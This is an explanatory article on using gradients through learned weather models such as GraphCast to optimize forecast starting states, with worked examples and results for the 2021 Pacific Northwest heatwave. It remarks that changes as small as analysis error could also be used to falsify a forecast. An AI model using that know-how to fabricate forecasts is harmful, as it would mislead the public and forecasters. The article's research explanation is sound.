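# Optimizing the initial conditions of learned weather models, and what it implies for manipulating forecasts

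## What is an initial condition, and why does a forecast depend on it?

Numerical weather prediction computes future weather from a description of present weather. A computer model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, calculates the state some minutes or hours later, and repeats the step until it reaches the day the forecaster wants. The state it starts from is called the initial condition. It consists of values for temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a grid that covers the globe and extends up through the atmosphere. A forecast's lead time is the time between its start and the moment it describes, so a forecast that starts on 1 June and describes 11 June has a lead time of ten days.

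For decades, forecasting models solved equations of physics. In the past few years, neural networks have joined them, learning from records of past weather to predict each state from the one before. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, judge that learned models now rival physics-based ones from a few hours to about a month ahead, using a fraction of the computing power. Learned models also make it easy to compute a gradient, which measures how much the forecast's error would change for a small change in each number of the initial condition. Physics-based models need a hand-built adjoint model to do this. Researchers have used gradients to search for small changes to a past day's starting state that would have produced a far better forecast. Their findings bear on where forecast errors come from and how someone might manipulate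 a forecast.

### From observations to a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that runs one of the leading global forecasting systems, starts with observations from satellites, surface stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. These observations cluster over land and along flight routes rather than forming a grid, and many satellite instruments measure radiation, from which ECMWF has to infer temperature or humidity. ECMWF therefore combines the observations with a short-range forecast, which has a value at every grid point, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. This process, called data assimilation, produces the analysis, which is the best estimate of the atmosphere at a given time. The analysis starts the next forecast, the first hours of that forecast feed into the next analysis, and the cycle repeats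 around the clock.

*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes one version of the procedure, which works in 12-hour windows. For the window from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, the system takes a state from the previous short forecast as its first guess, runs the model through the window, and calculates what every instrument would have recorded if that run were correct. It subtracts these values from the actual readings, then adjusts the state at the start of the window to reduce the mismatch, but only as far as the estimated uncertainties of the first guess and the observations justify. It then runs the window again. Three rounds of this produce the analysis. A new short forecast from the 18:00 analysis supplies the first guess for the window that opens at 21:00. Meteorologists call the method four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, because it fits the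 model to observations over a period of time.

Learned models have replaced the last step in this chain and left the others mostly unchanged. Most of them still start from an analysis, as Beucler and colleagues point out, so a physics-based model still shapes the neural network's starting state. Exceptions are in development. ECMWF runs a prototype that skips the analysis and instead steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks, then forecasts from there.

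### ERA5 and the error in every analysis

Training a learned model requires decades of analyses. The archive of a working forecast centre is poorly suited to this because the centre keeps upgrading its system, and the record jumps with each upgrade. A reanalysis avoids the jumps caused by upgrades by running one fixed version of the assimilation system over the whole historical record of observations.

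ERA5 is ECMWF's reanalysis, built with the version of its model that the centre used in 2016. It gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour from 1940 onwards, on a grid of about 31 km with 137 vertical levels. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, describes it as a key training dataset for AI weather prediction worldwide. The first data from its successor are expected towards the end of 2027. In most experiments on initial conditions, the developers trained the model on ERA5, and the researchers start the forecast from it and score the forecast against it. This makes ERA5 a convenient stand-in for the true atmosphere, although it is still an estimate.

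No analysis is free of error. Instruments err, and large parts of the ocean have few of them. A 31 km grid cannot hold a single thunderstorm. Where observations are thin, the analysis falls back on the short forecast and inherits the faults of the model behind it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, cite earlier work by Privé and Errico on exactly this: data assimilation writes systematic model errors into the analysis in poorly observed regions and so carries them into the next forecast. (Vonich and Hakim, atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, ran the main optimization experiments in this field.)

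The gap between a reanalysis and measurements can be wide for quantities that are hard to estimate, such as wind gusts. When Storm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, the strongest measured gust was 40.6 metres per second. ERA5 has 32.7, and an early run of ERA6, with a grid more than twice as fine, has 38.7. Temperature is easier to estimate, with errors ranging from tenths of a kelvin to about a kelvin. As one indication of this, *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024) changed ERA5's temperatures by a median of 0.05 K and a maximum of roughly 0.8 to 1 K, and describes changes of that size as similar to observation and analysis errors.

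ERA5 includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, made with an ensemble. In forecasting, an ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and its spread shows the range of outcomes. ERA5 instead runs ten lower-resolution copies of the assimilation, and the analysis is less certain where they disagree. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* warns that the spread is probably too narrow, so a reader who takes it at face value will trust ERA5 too much.

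### How errors grow

A tenth of a kelvin would hardly matter if it stayed a tenth of a kelvin. But the atmosphere is chaotic: two nearly identical states drift apart, and for a while they do so exponentially, with the difference doubling in a roughly fixed time and then doubling again. In the heatwave study Vonich and Hakim found that the forecast error over the Pacific Northwest doubled about every 1.4 days. Ten days hold a little over seven such doublings, and

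$$2^{10/1.4} \approx 141,$$

so the error grows about 140-fold in ten days.

The quantity that doubles here is the loss, a weighted squared error that the optimization tries to reduce, so the typical size of the error grows only by the square root of 141, or about 12. If temperature errors grew at this average rate, an initial error of 0.5 K would become about 6 K, enough to make a record heatwave look like an ordinary warm spell in the forecast.

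By the same calculation, halving the initial error shifts the whole curve later by one doubling time, which at this rate is about 2.8 days for the typical size of the error. Each further halving adds another 2.8 days, so by this reasoning a forecast could reach any lead time if the initial error were small enough. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) makes this point for simple chaotic systems, but adds that the gain is logarithmic, so each extra day requires cutting the error by the same proportion again.

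Meteorologists speak of a two-week limit on useful forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces this limit to Charney and colleagues, who reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early general circulation model, a physics-based simulation of the whole atmosphere. An extrapolation from that rate gave a limit of about two weeks. At the limit, the error stops growing because the forecast is no closer to the truth than a random day from the same season.

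The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small motions, such as gusts and single clouds, become unpredictable much sooner than large ones, such as winter storms. An error at the smallest scale spreads quickly to the next scale up, then more slowly at each step until it reaches systems thousands of kilometres wide. The phrase "butterfly effect", which comes from Lorenz, strictly refers to this process. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last and largest step takes five days and each step below it takes 0.6 times as long as the one above: 5 days, 3 days, 1.8 days and so on. However many steps there are, the total never exceeds 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 days. Better observations confine the initial error to smaller scales, which adds steps at the short end of the series, but those steps add only hours and then minutes. In a system like this, the limit is finite, and shrinking the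 initial error cannot extend it.

Whether the real atmosphere behaves this way is less settled than popular accounts suggest. Lorenz's 1969 model left out dissipation and the baroclinic processes that build storms from the temperature contrast between tropics and poles, a criticism he later acknowledged. Vonich and Hakim collect more recent estimates of the predictability limit, which are longer. Zhang and colleagues calculated in 2019 that cutting today's initial error tenfold would extend mid-latitude forecast skill to about 15 days. In simulations fine enough to represent convection, errors level off at 17 days in the mid-latitudes and beyond 20 in the tropics, and ensemble averages keep some skill to about 23 days.

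The limit also depends on the quantity being forecast. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, notes that the two-week limit applies to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a smooth, large-scale field about 5 km up. The limit is one to three days for the intensity of a tropical cyclone that has peaked, and one to two days for rain from convective systems.

### The learned models

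Vonich and Hakim optimize initial conditions through GraphCast, a graph neural network from Google DeepMind that passes information between points on a mesh around the globe. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart, predicts the state six hours after the later one, and then uses its own output as input for the next step. Vonich and Hakim use the small version, which has 36.7 million parameters and a 1° grid (about 110 km at the equator) and was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Even on that coarse grid, one state holds more than five million numbers, and an experimenter can alter any of them.

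Huawei's Pangu-Weather adapts the transformer, the type of network used in language models, to the globe. It works on a finer grid of 0.25° and has separate versions for different time steps, including one hour and 24 hours. In these experiments, researchers mainly use it as a second model on which to test a change they computed with GraphCast.

Nvidia and its partners developed FourCastNet, which processes weather fields largely as sums of waves. A second version adapted the mathematics to a sphere, and FourCastNet3 generates large ensembles directly.

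NeuralGCM, from Google Research, combines a physics solver that computes the large-scale flow with a neural network that supplies the effect of everything too small for the grid, such as clouds. Both parts are differentiable, so gradients pass through the entire model.

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a plausible next state. Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeated runs from the same analysis make an ensemble.

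ECMWF uses its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), for operational forecasts. According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version became operational on 25 February 2025. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed on 1 July, running alongside the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) (ECMWF, 2025). Both moved to version 2 on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF then stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Microsoft's Aurora. AIFS ENS runs four times a day, out to 15 days, with 50 perturbed members and a control.

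AIFS ENS starts from the IFS's initial condition, and the IFS upgrade in May showed how closely it depends on that input. When ECMWF started the old AIFS ENS from the upgraded IFS's data, its performance fell, so the centre had to replace both systems on the same day. The new analyses were presumably no worse as descriptions of the atmosphere, but the network had been fitted to the old kind.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models operationally since late June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended aids it uses to forecast storm track and intensity. It also uses AI models from ECMWF and the National Weather Service. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations division, says that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next and that specialists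 still decide which to believe.

### Changing the start on purpose

The optimization experiments are hindcasts, forecasts of past events whose outcomes the researchers already know. The researchers first run the model from the unaltered initial condition to get the control forecast. Then they alter the initial condition and run the model again. The change to the initial condition is called the perturbation, and comparing the two forecasts shows its effect.

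Forecast centres have long used perturbations to make ensembles, but those perturbations are meant to sample the uncertainty, not to steer a given member toward a particular storm. An optimized perturbation is chosen to bring the forecast closer to a target. In Vonich and Hakim's work, the target is the weather that actually occurred, as recorded in ERA5. But the calculation needs only a target and a way to measure the distance to it, so the target could also be a heatwave that never happened. If changes no larger than the errors already in the analysis can repair a forecast, they might also be able to falsify one.

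## How is an initial condition optimized through a learned model?

To improve a starting state, a researcher needs to know which of its numbers matter to the forecast. The simplest way to find out is to change something, run the forecast again and compare it with the original. Errico (1997) points out in *What Is an Adjoint Model?* that this shows the effect of only one perturbation, and another of the same size in the same region may have a very different effect. Testing each number separately is impractical because a single GraphCast state would need more than five million forecasts. An adjoint model calculates the forecast's sensitivity to every number from one forecast and one backward calculation.

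### The adjoint method

Let $a$ stand for the initial condition, written as one long list of numbers, and $b$ for the forecast. The researcher picks a single number $J$ that measures something about $b$, such as the squared temperature error over a region or the central pressure of a cyclone. The model gets from $a$ to $b$ in many short steps. For a small enough change, step $n$ acts like multiplication by a matrix $M_n$, whose entries record how far each number after the step moves when a number before it moves. Chaining the steps gives the change $b'$ in the forecast that follows from a change $a'$ in the start:

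$$b' = M_N \cdots M_2 M_1\, a'$$

Meteorologists call code that does this a tangent linear model. It still handles one perturbation at a time. The adjoint model uses the same matrices with their rows and columns swapped, in the opposite order:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = M_1^{T} M_2^{T} \cdots M_N^{T}\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial b}$$

The last factor is easy to write down because $J$ is a simple formula. For a squared temperature error, it is twice the error at each point, multiplied by that point's share of the area. Each matrix then carries this sensitivity, not the weather itself, one step closer to the start. The resulting gradient has one entry for every number in the initial condition. To estimate how any small change to the initial condition would affect $J$ without running a new forecast, we multiply each entry by the change in the corresponding number and add up the products.

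The estimate holds only for small changes. The matrices describe how perturbations grow along the control forecast, so they become inaccurate once the perturbed forecast has moved far from the control. Sources differ on how soon that happens. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Tangent linear approximation* gives two to three days for dry models of mid-latitude weather systems, with some qualitative use beyond that. Vonich and Hakim put the limit at about five days. Errico thought the period was longer than many would expect but gave no general figure, because it depends on the weather situation, the size and shape of the perturbation, and the quantity of interest.

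Physics-based models also contain switches, such as a convection scheme that starts to act once a column of air becomes unstable enough. The response has no well-defined derivative at the threshold. Developers approximate such parts or leave them out of the gradient calculation, so the gradient is often inexact even for tiny changes. They also have to write the tangent linear and adjoint code themselves, which is slow, laborious work. Running the full model again takes a lot of computing, so most sensitivity studies make only one backward pass.

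Data assimilation repeats the pass. The 4D-Var procedure behind ERA5 uses an adjoint to find its adjustments, over a window of only 12 hours. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop makes several passes with the linearized model, and the outer loop then runs the full model again and linearizes around the new result.

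### Searching with the full model

The linear approximation also distorts the search for the most harmful starting error. In a linear model, doubling a perturbation doubles its effect, so the worst direction is the same at every size. In the full model it can change with size. Mu, Duan and Wang (2003), in *Conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation and its applications*, therefore defined the worst perturbation through the full model, subject to a size limit $\delta$:

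$$J(u_0^*) = \max_{\|u_0\| \le \delta} \; \bigl\| M(U_0 + u_0) - M(U_0) \bigr\|$$

Here $U_0$ is the control's initial condition, $u_0$ is a perturbation, and $M$ is the full model run to the chosen time. The vertical bars denote size. The perturbation $u_0^*$ that solves the problem is called the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation, where "conditional" refers to the size limit.

Mu and colleagues tried it on a model of El Niño with two variables, the surface temperature of the eastern Pacific and the depth of its warm upper layer. With perturbations limited to 0.10 in the model's units, the nonlinear optimum, added in January, grew into an El Niño within 12 months, but the linear optimum of the same size did not. For very small perturbations the two agreed, as expected. Mu and colleagues also drew a large random sample of perturbations no larger than 0.20, and none had a larger effect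 than the nonlinear optimum.

This approach needs many runs of the full model and its adjoint, which is manageable with two variables but difficult with millions. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather* (Pu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies applying the approach to tropical cyclones usually kept to windows of less than 48 hours. Pu and colleagues replaced the physics-based model with FuXi, a learned model on a 0.25° grid, and optimized five-day forecasts of twelve Pacific cyclones, with 200 rounds of optimization.

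### What learned models changed

Learned models run fast, and software can differentiate them automatically. A neural network consists of layers of multiplications and additions with a simple nonlinear function between them, and each of these operations has a known derivative. A framework such as JAX, which GraphCast uses, can therefore apply the chain rule through an entire forecast, so nobody has to write a separate adjoint model.

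Optimizing an initial condition uses the same gradient calculation as training the network. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights, the millions of numbers inside the network, so that its forecasts fit past weather. To optimize an initial condition, researchers hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. Vonich and Hakim trace the technique from image recognition to a 2020 study by Toms and colleagues, which used it to find the sea-surface temperature pattern that a network associated most strongly with El Niño.

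Learned models run fast enough that the optimization doesn't need the linear approximation. Hakim and Agrawal drop the inner loop. In each round, they run the full model forward and compute a new gradient around the latest forecast, and they do 1,000 rounds per case.

The resulting gradient is exact for the network, apart from rounding, but it may not be right for the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim caution that their method inherits the learned model's faults, including weak small-scale motion and errors that grow differently than in physics-based models when the perturbation is very small.

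### The algorithm

For the 2021 heatwave, Vonich and Hakim proceeded as follows.

1. Take two ERA5 states, one for the start of the forecast and one for six hours earlier, since GraphCast needs both. Together they form the first input.
2. With the weights frozen, run GraphCast forward to the end of the window. For the main case this was ten days, or 40 steps.
3. Compute the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by comparing the forecast with ERA5.
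4. Carry the gradient of the loss back through every step to both input states.
5. Move the input a little way against the gradient:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

6. Return to step 2 with the new input. Stop when the loss levels off, or after 100 rounds.

Step 3 needs ERA5 for the whole window, so the method works only on hindcasts. The optimization can change any weather value in the two input states, but not the land-sea mask, the surface elevation or the incoming sunlight.

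The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each move. The equation shows plain gradient descent, but Vonich and Hakim use a standard variant called Adam, which divides a running average of each number's recent gradients by a running estimate of their usual size. Each number therefore moves by roughly $\eta$ per round, whether its gradient is large or small. With $\eta = 0.001$ and 100 rounds, no number can move much further than about 0.1 in the optimization's units. This limit alone keeps the altered state fairly close to ERA5.

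### What the loss counts

Vonich and Hakim adopted the loss with which GraphCast's developers trained the model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\;\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\;\sum_{j} s_j\, w_j\, a_i \left(\hat{x}^{\,t_0+\tau}_{i,j} - x^{\,t_0+\tau}_{i,j}\right)^2$$

The bracket is the forecast value $\hat{x}$ minus the ERA5 value $x$ for one variable at one height ($j$), at one grid point ($i$) and one time step ($\tau$). The formula squares each difference, weights it, sums over variables and heights, and averages over the $|G|$ grid points and $T$ time steps.

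The weight $s_j$ puts errors in different quantities on a common scale. GraphCast's developers computed it from how much each quantity usually changes between time steps, so each error is measured relative to that quantity's normal variation. As a made-up example, if temperature at some height typically changes by 1 K per step and wind by 2 metres per second, a wind error of 2 metres per second adds as much to the loss as a temperature error of 1 K.

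The weight $w_j$ depends on pressure. It is largest at the surface and decreases with height, so errors near the ground count for more than errors in the stratosphere.

The weight $a_i$ is the area of the grid cell. Meridians converge towards the poles, so on a 1° grid a cell at 60° latitude covers half the area of one at the equator. Without this weight, the closely spaced points near the poles would have too much influence.

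Late steps dominate the average over time because forecast errors grow, even though the average weights every step equally. In the heatwave case, errors double every 1.4 days, so the last 1.4 days of a ten-day window contribute about half of the total error, and the optimization mostly targets the end of the forecast.

To optimize for the Pacific Northwest alone, Vonich and Hakim restricted $G$ to the grid points between 42° and 60° north and between 110° and 130° west, and left the rest of the formula and algorithm unchanged.

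### A worked example

Suppose that one pattern in the starting state, say slightly warmer air over part of the Pacific, grows eightfold by the end of the forecast, and that the control forecast misses the truth by 4 units. Adding an amount $a$ of the pattern changes the forecast by $8a$. The loss is then

$$J(a) = (8a - 4)^2, \qquad \frac{dJ}{da} = 16\,(8a - 4).$$

At $a = 0$ the gradient is −64. With a step size of 0.005, the first update moves $a$ to $0.005 \times 64 = 0.32$, and the miss shrinks to $4 - 8 \times 0.32 = 1.44$.

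| Round | Amount of the pattern, $a$ | Remaining miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.19 |

Each round reduces the miss to 36% of its previous value, so $a$ approaches 0.5, where the forecast is perfect. The growth factor is always 8 in this example, but in a weather model it depends on the starting state, so the algorithm has to rerun the forecast and compute a new gradient each round.

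If the pattern in the example grows by a factor $g$, each round multiplies the miss by $1 - 2g^2\eta$, so the method diverges once the step size $\eta$ exceeds $1/g^2$. That limit is about 0.016 for eightfold growth, but it would drop to about 0.00024 if the pattern grew 64-fold over a longer forecast. The earlier step of 0.005 would then turn a miss of 4 into a miss of 160 in a single round. Adam reduces this problem, but Vonich and Hakim still cut the learning rate tenfold for windows longer than 14 days.

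A random change of the same size moves the forecast much less. Suppose the state has 1,000 numbers and only one direction in that space affects the forecast quantity of interest. A random perturbation of size 0.5 is spread over all 1,000 directions, so its typical component along the one that matters is $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. This moves the forecast by about $8 \times 0.016 \approx 0.13$ units, while the optimized change moves it by 4. Even the best of 1,000 random perturbations would move the forecast by only about 0.4 units in the right direction.

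Hakim and Agrawal optimized a perturbation that changed the forecast track of Hurricane Fiona (2022) and made its forecast central pressure much lower. They then ran 1,000 forecasts from random temperature perturbations with the same mean-square size as the optimized one over part of the Atlantic. None produced a storm close to the optimized one in position or strength. Pu and colleagues also found that their optimized perturbation changed the forecast of Typhoon Chanthu more than random perturbations of equal amplitude did.

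The example exaggerates the gap, since perturbations to the atmosphere can grow in many directions and a random one will have components in several of them. But the number of dimensions still matters a great deal. Mu and colleagues could confirm their optimum by random sampling because their El Niño model had only two variables, and a modest number of points covers a disk. Random sampling would cover almost none of a space with millions of dimensions.

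### Reaching longer lead times

In the heatwave study, the gradients became harder to follow beyond about five days. At long lead times, the loss has many local minima and saddle points as a function of the initial state, and gradient descent can stop at a poor one. For their study of the year 2020, Vonich and Hakim therefore lengthened the optimization window in stages. They first optimized a two-day forecast, then extended the window to five days, eight days, and so on in three-day increments, starting each stage from the previous result. Each short problem is fairly easy, and its solution is close to a good solution of the next. They began with two days so that the forecast error had time to become distinct from the error already present in ERA5. Swanson and colleagues used a similar strategy for 4D-Var in 1998.

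Vonich and Hakim ran 100 rounds of optimization for each window shorter than 10 days, 50 for those between 10 and 20 days, and 25 for longer ones. They also lowered the learning rate progressively once the window passed 14 days. A run that ends at 32 days has eleven windows and 575 rounds. Its forward passes cover about 6,850 days of weather in total, nearly 19 years, and the software carries gradients back through all of it. The optimization takes about four hours on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor for data centres. Running ten times as many rounds brought no appreciable further improvement.

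Longer windows also need more precise arithmetic. The heatwave study used a 16-bit number format that holds two or three significant digits, and irregularities in the graphics processor's calculations made repeated forecasts from the same start drift apart. Vonich and Hakim suspected that this format was one reason they found no benefit beyond about 22.5 days. In the later study, they used 32-bit numbers for all 732 forecasts, up to 14 days. For 61 of the start dates, one every sixth day, they used 64-bit numbers and went up to 32 days.

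A rough calculation shows why the number format matters. Vonich and Hakim found that the difference between two nearly identical states in GraphCast doubles about once a day. A 32-bit number has a relative rounding error of about $2^{-24}$. After 14 doublings the error is $2^{-10}$, about a thousandth of the value, which does little harm. After 32 doublings it would nominally be $2^{8}$, or 256 times the value, so rounding errors would have ruined the forecast long before the end. A 64-bit number starts with an error of about $2^{-53}$, which after 32 doublings is $2^{-21}$, less than a millionth of the value.

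Memory limits the length of the forecast window, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every forward step. The A100's 80 GB can hold at most 128 steps, or 32 days. At that length, the optimization adjusts two states to match 128, so it can change about 1.6% as many values as it has to fit. Vonich and Hakim expect longer windows to bring only modest gains.

The optimization did not enforce physical limits, so it occasionally produced slightly negative humidity or rainfall. Vonich and Hakim reset those values to zero and report that this had a negligible effect on the results.

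### Keeping the change small and smooth

Vonich and Hakim's loss has no term for the size of the perturbation. Adam's short steps limit the perturbation somewhat, as does the early part of the window, since an initial condition that worsens the first day of the forecast raises the loss. The second limit is weak because late errors dominate the average. In the heatwave case, the forecast from the optimized initial condition was worse than the control at lead times under a day and better after that. Vonich and Hakim also report that the technique can add rapidly decaying noise to the initial condition, and they suggest a regularization term in the loss to discourage this.

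Hakim and Agrawal use two terms of this kind. They worked with NeuralGCM on a coarse 2.8° grid, and their loss is

$$J = (x_G - g)^2 + \frac{\alpha_i}{N}\sum (x_T - \bar{x}_T)^2 + \frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum (x_G^{+} - x_G)^2$$

The first term compares the forecast height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface at one place and time with a chosen target, $g$. A low height there means a deep storm. The second term grows as the altered temperatures, $x_T$, move away from those of ERA5, $\bar{x}_T$, at $N$ points. The third measures the tendency, which is how much the height field changes in the model's first one-hour step, from $x_G$ to $x_G^{+}$. The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_t$ scale the second and third terms, which act as penalties, and are 10,000 and 100 in the standard experiment.

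Without the size penalty, the optimization can move the initial condition any distance from the observed state if that improves the target. For Fiona, the control forecast had a minimum pressure of 976 hPa. Optimization lowered it to 919 hPa with the standard penalty weight, 940 hPa with five times that weight, 950 hPa with ten times, and 896 hPa with no penalty. Hakim and Agrawal say the weight is arbitrary and up to the user, so the strength of such a storm means little unless the weight is known.

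Without the tendency penalty, noise builds up from one round to the next. When pressure and wind are out of balance, the imbalance produces fast waves that die out early in the forecast. These waves have hardly any effect by the target time, two days later, so the target term barely penalizes the imbalance. Adam probably makes this worse, because it changes a value with a tiny gradient about as much as one with a large gradient.

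Pu and colleagues instead set a hard limit on the perturbation's energy, a measure that combines wind, temperature and surface pressure. The limit is 0.4 m² s⁻², roughly the size of the error in an analysis. When an update would exceed it, the algorithm projects the perturbation back within the limit. They also remove features smaller than 2°, about 200 km, from the gradient because those scales could make the calculation unstable.

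A cap or a mean-square penalty controls how large a change is but pays no attention to its shape. Scattered spikes of half a kelvin cost as much as a smooth warm patch with the same mean square. The background term in 4D-Var, which holds the analysis close to the previous short forecast $x_b$, does separate the two:

$$J_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - x_b)^{T} B^{-1} (x - x_b)$$

The matrix $B$ describes how large forecast errors usually are and which of them occur together, so the penalty is small for a change that resembles a typical forecast error and large for an unnatural one. In *Potential of 4d-VAR for exigent forecasting of severe weather*, Hoffman, Henderson and Nehrkorn (2019) add that, under suitable assumptions, the final value of this penalty indicates how likely the altered initial condition is. A plain mean-square penalty cannot indicate this.

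Plotkin, Webber and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing simulated tropical cyclone intensity with action minimization*, used such a matrix to keep their changes realistic while they strengthened two simulated hurricanes in a physics-based model. They estimated the matrix from the differences between 12-hour and 24-hour forecasts over several months, so it is accurate for average conditions but not necessarily for cyclones.

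## How much forecast error has optimization removed?

In late June 2021, a heatwave hit the Pacific Northwest of the United States and southwestern Canada. Portland reached 43°C, and the heat melted train power lines, destroyed crops and caused hundreds of deaths, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Vonich and Hakim first demonstrated their method on this heatwave, in a paper published in 2024. They then repeated the test for two start times on every day of 2020 to check whether the heatwave result was typical.

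### Why the heatwave looked improvable

Heat like this comes with a ridge, a region where the pressure surfaces high in the atmosphere bulge upwards. Air sinks and warms under a ridge, and the sky stays clear. In a trough the surfaces dip, which usually brings cooler weather. The control forecast, which started from ERA5's state for 20 June, predicted a trough over the region on 30 June, but there was a ridge. It therefore got the whole pattern wrong as well as the peak temperature.

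Researchers later ran eight learned models on the heatwave (AIFS, GenCast, NeuralGCM, GraphCast, FuXi, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet). They found them about as good as ECMWF's physics-based IFS, and both kinds of model forecast the heatwave accurately only when they started less than seven days ahead. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) describes a less favorable evaluation by Pasche and colleagues, in which GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet all underestimated the peak temperature. Their errors near Vancouver, Seattle and Portland were more than twice the IFS's ten-day error, and in Portland up to four times as large. Both findings can be right, because a forecast can have the ridge in the right place and still be much too cool in one city at the hottest hour.

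A ten-day forecast can fail because of errors in the starting state or in the model. Some evidence pointed to the starting state. Leach and colleagues reported in 2024 that one member of a 250-member IFS ensemble had forecast the heatwave accurately 12 days ahead, so at least one state close to the analysis could lead the IFS to the right outcome. Forecasters had no way at the time to distinguish that member from the other 249, and its success could have been luck. But it gave Vonich and Hakim a reason to search for such a state deliberately.

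### What the optimization achieved

GraphCast's training data end in 2015, so they don't include the heatwave. Vonich and Hakim optimized the model's ten-day forecast twice, once with the global loss and once with the loss restricted to the Pacific Northwest.

Optimizing with the global loss cut the day-ten error over the Pacific Northwest by about 85%. The regional loss cut it by over 90%, or roughly 94% according to Eos. The regional problem is easier because only errors in one small part of the map count, whereas the global loss balances improvements over Oregon against errors over Siberia or the Southern Ocean. For the same reason, the initial conditions found with the regional loss won't necessarily improve the forecast anywhere else.

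These percentages refer to squared error, so they sound larger than the change a forecaster would notice. An 85% cut leaves 15% of the squared error, and $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$, so the typical error shrinks to about 39% of its old size. If the control forecast had been 10 K too cold somewhere, the optimized forecast would still be off by about 4 K after an 85% cut, or about 2.5 K after a 94% cut. This is still a very large improvement for a ten-day forecast.

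The regional error also grew more slowly in the two optimized forecasts, doubling about every 2.5 and 3.5 days, compared with every 1.4 days in the control. At these rates, the error would grow over ten days by factors of about 16 and 7, compared with 141. If all three forecasts had started with the same error, the optimized ones would have ended with roughly 11% and 5% of the control's, which is close to the reductions that Vonich and Hakim report.

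The two forecasts did not start with the same error, however, and the optimized forecast was worse than the control for most of the first day. This is partly because the researchers verify against ERA5, which is also the control's starting point, so the control's initial error is exactly zero and any altered state starts with an error. If ERA5 had the wrong temperature over part of the Pacific on 20 June and the optimization corrected it, the correction would count as an error until it improved the forecast downstream. The same thing would happen if the change was wrong for the atmosphere and merely suited GraphCast. Forecasters saw this pattern before learned models existed. As Vonich and Hakim note, Isaksen and colleagues found in 2005 that perturbations chosen with physics-based adjoint models to reduce the 48-hour error often made the first 12 hours worse.

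A better forecast on day ten doesn't establish that the initial state is closer to the real atmosphere of 20 June. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* therefore goes further than its experiment supports when it describes the result as a more accurate reconstruction of the conditions that led to the heatwave. Vonich and Hakim checked this in two ways, by starting Pangu-Weather from the same state and by removing the small scales from the perturbation. In this case, both left similar improvements.

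### How small the changes were

The changes to the starting state were small. Half of the temperature changes were under 0.05 K, and the largest was 0.81 K. The median change in sea-level pressure was 0.06 hPa, and the largest was 0.71 hPa. Pressure contours on weather maps are usually 4 hPa apart, so a forecaster comparing the original chart with the altered one would struggle to tell which was which.

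The 2024 preprint gives inconsistent figures for humidity. Its text describes changes of about 1 gram of water per kilogram of air, but its table has a maximum of 0.26. The later results for 2020 fit the table better. At the 700 hPa level, about 3 km up, the changes had a standard deviation of 0.16 grams per kilogram even at the grid point where they varied most, and a change of 1 gram per kilogram would be about six times that.

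The study of 2020 has a fuller set of sizes, which come from the 732 optimizations of 14-day forecasts:

| Quantity | Size of the average change | Standard deviation, global mean | Standard deviation, largest at any grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.04 K | 0.33 K | 0.68 K |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | 0.63 m | 5.0 m | 10.6 m |
| West–east wind at 200 hPa | 0.04 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
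| South–north wind at 200 hPa | 0.03 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.62 m/s |
| Humidity at 700 hPa | 0.02 g/kg | 0.08 g/kg | 0.16 g/kg |

The first column appears to show the average change over all 732 start times, after most of the warm and cold changes have cancelled. It can't be the size of a typical change. If changes at a grid point have a standard deviation of 0.33 K, their average size can't be 0.04 K unless nearly all of them are close to zero and a few are huge. The changes on a particular day are closer to the second column. Vonich and Hakim judge the average magnitude to be on the order of typical analysis error for every variable. The second column is the fairer basis for that comparison, since each forecast starts from one altered state and not from the average of all of them.

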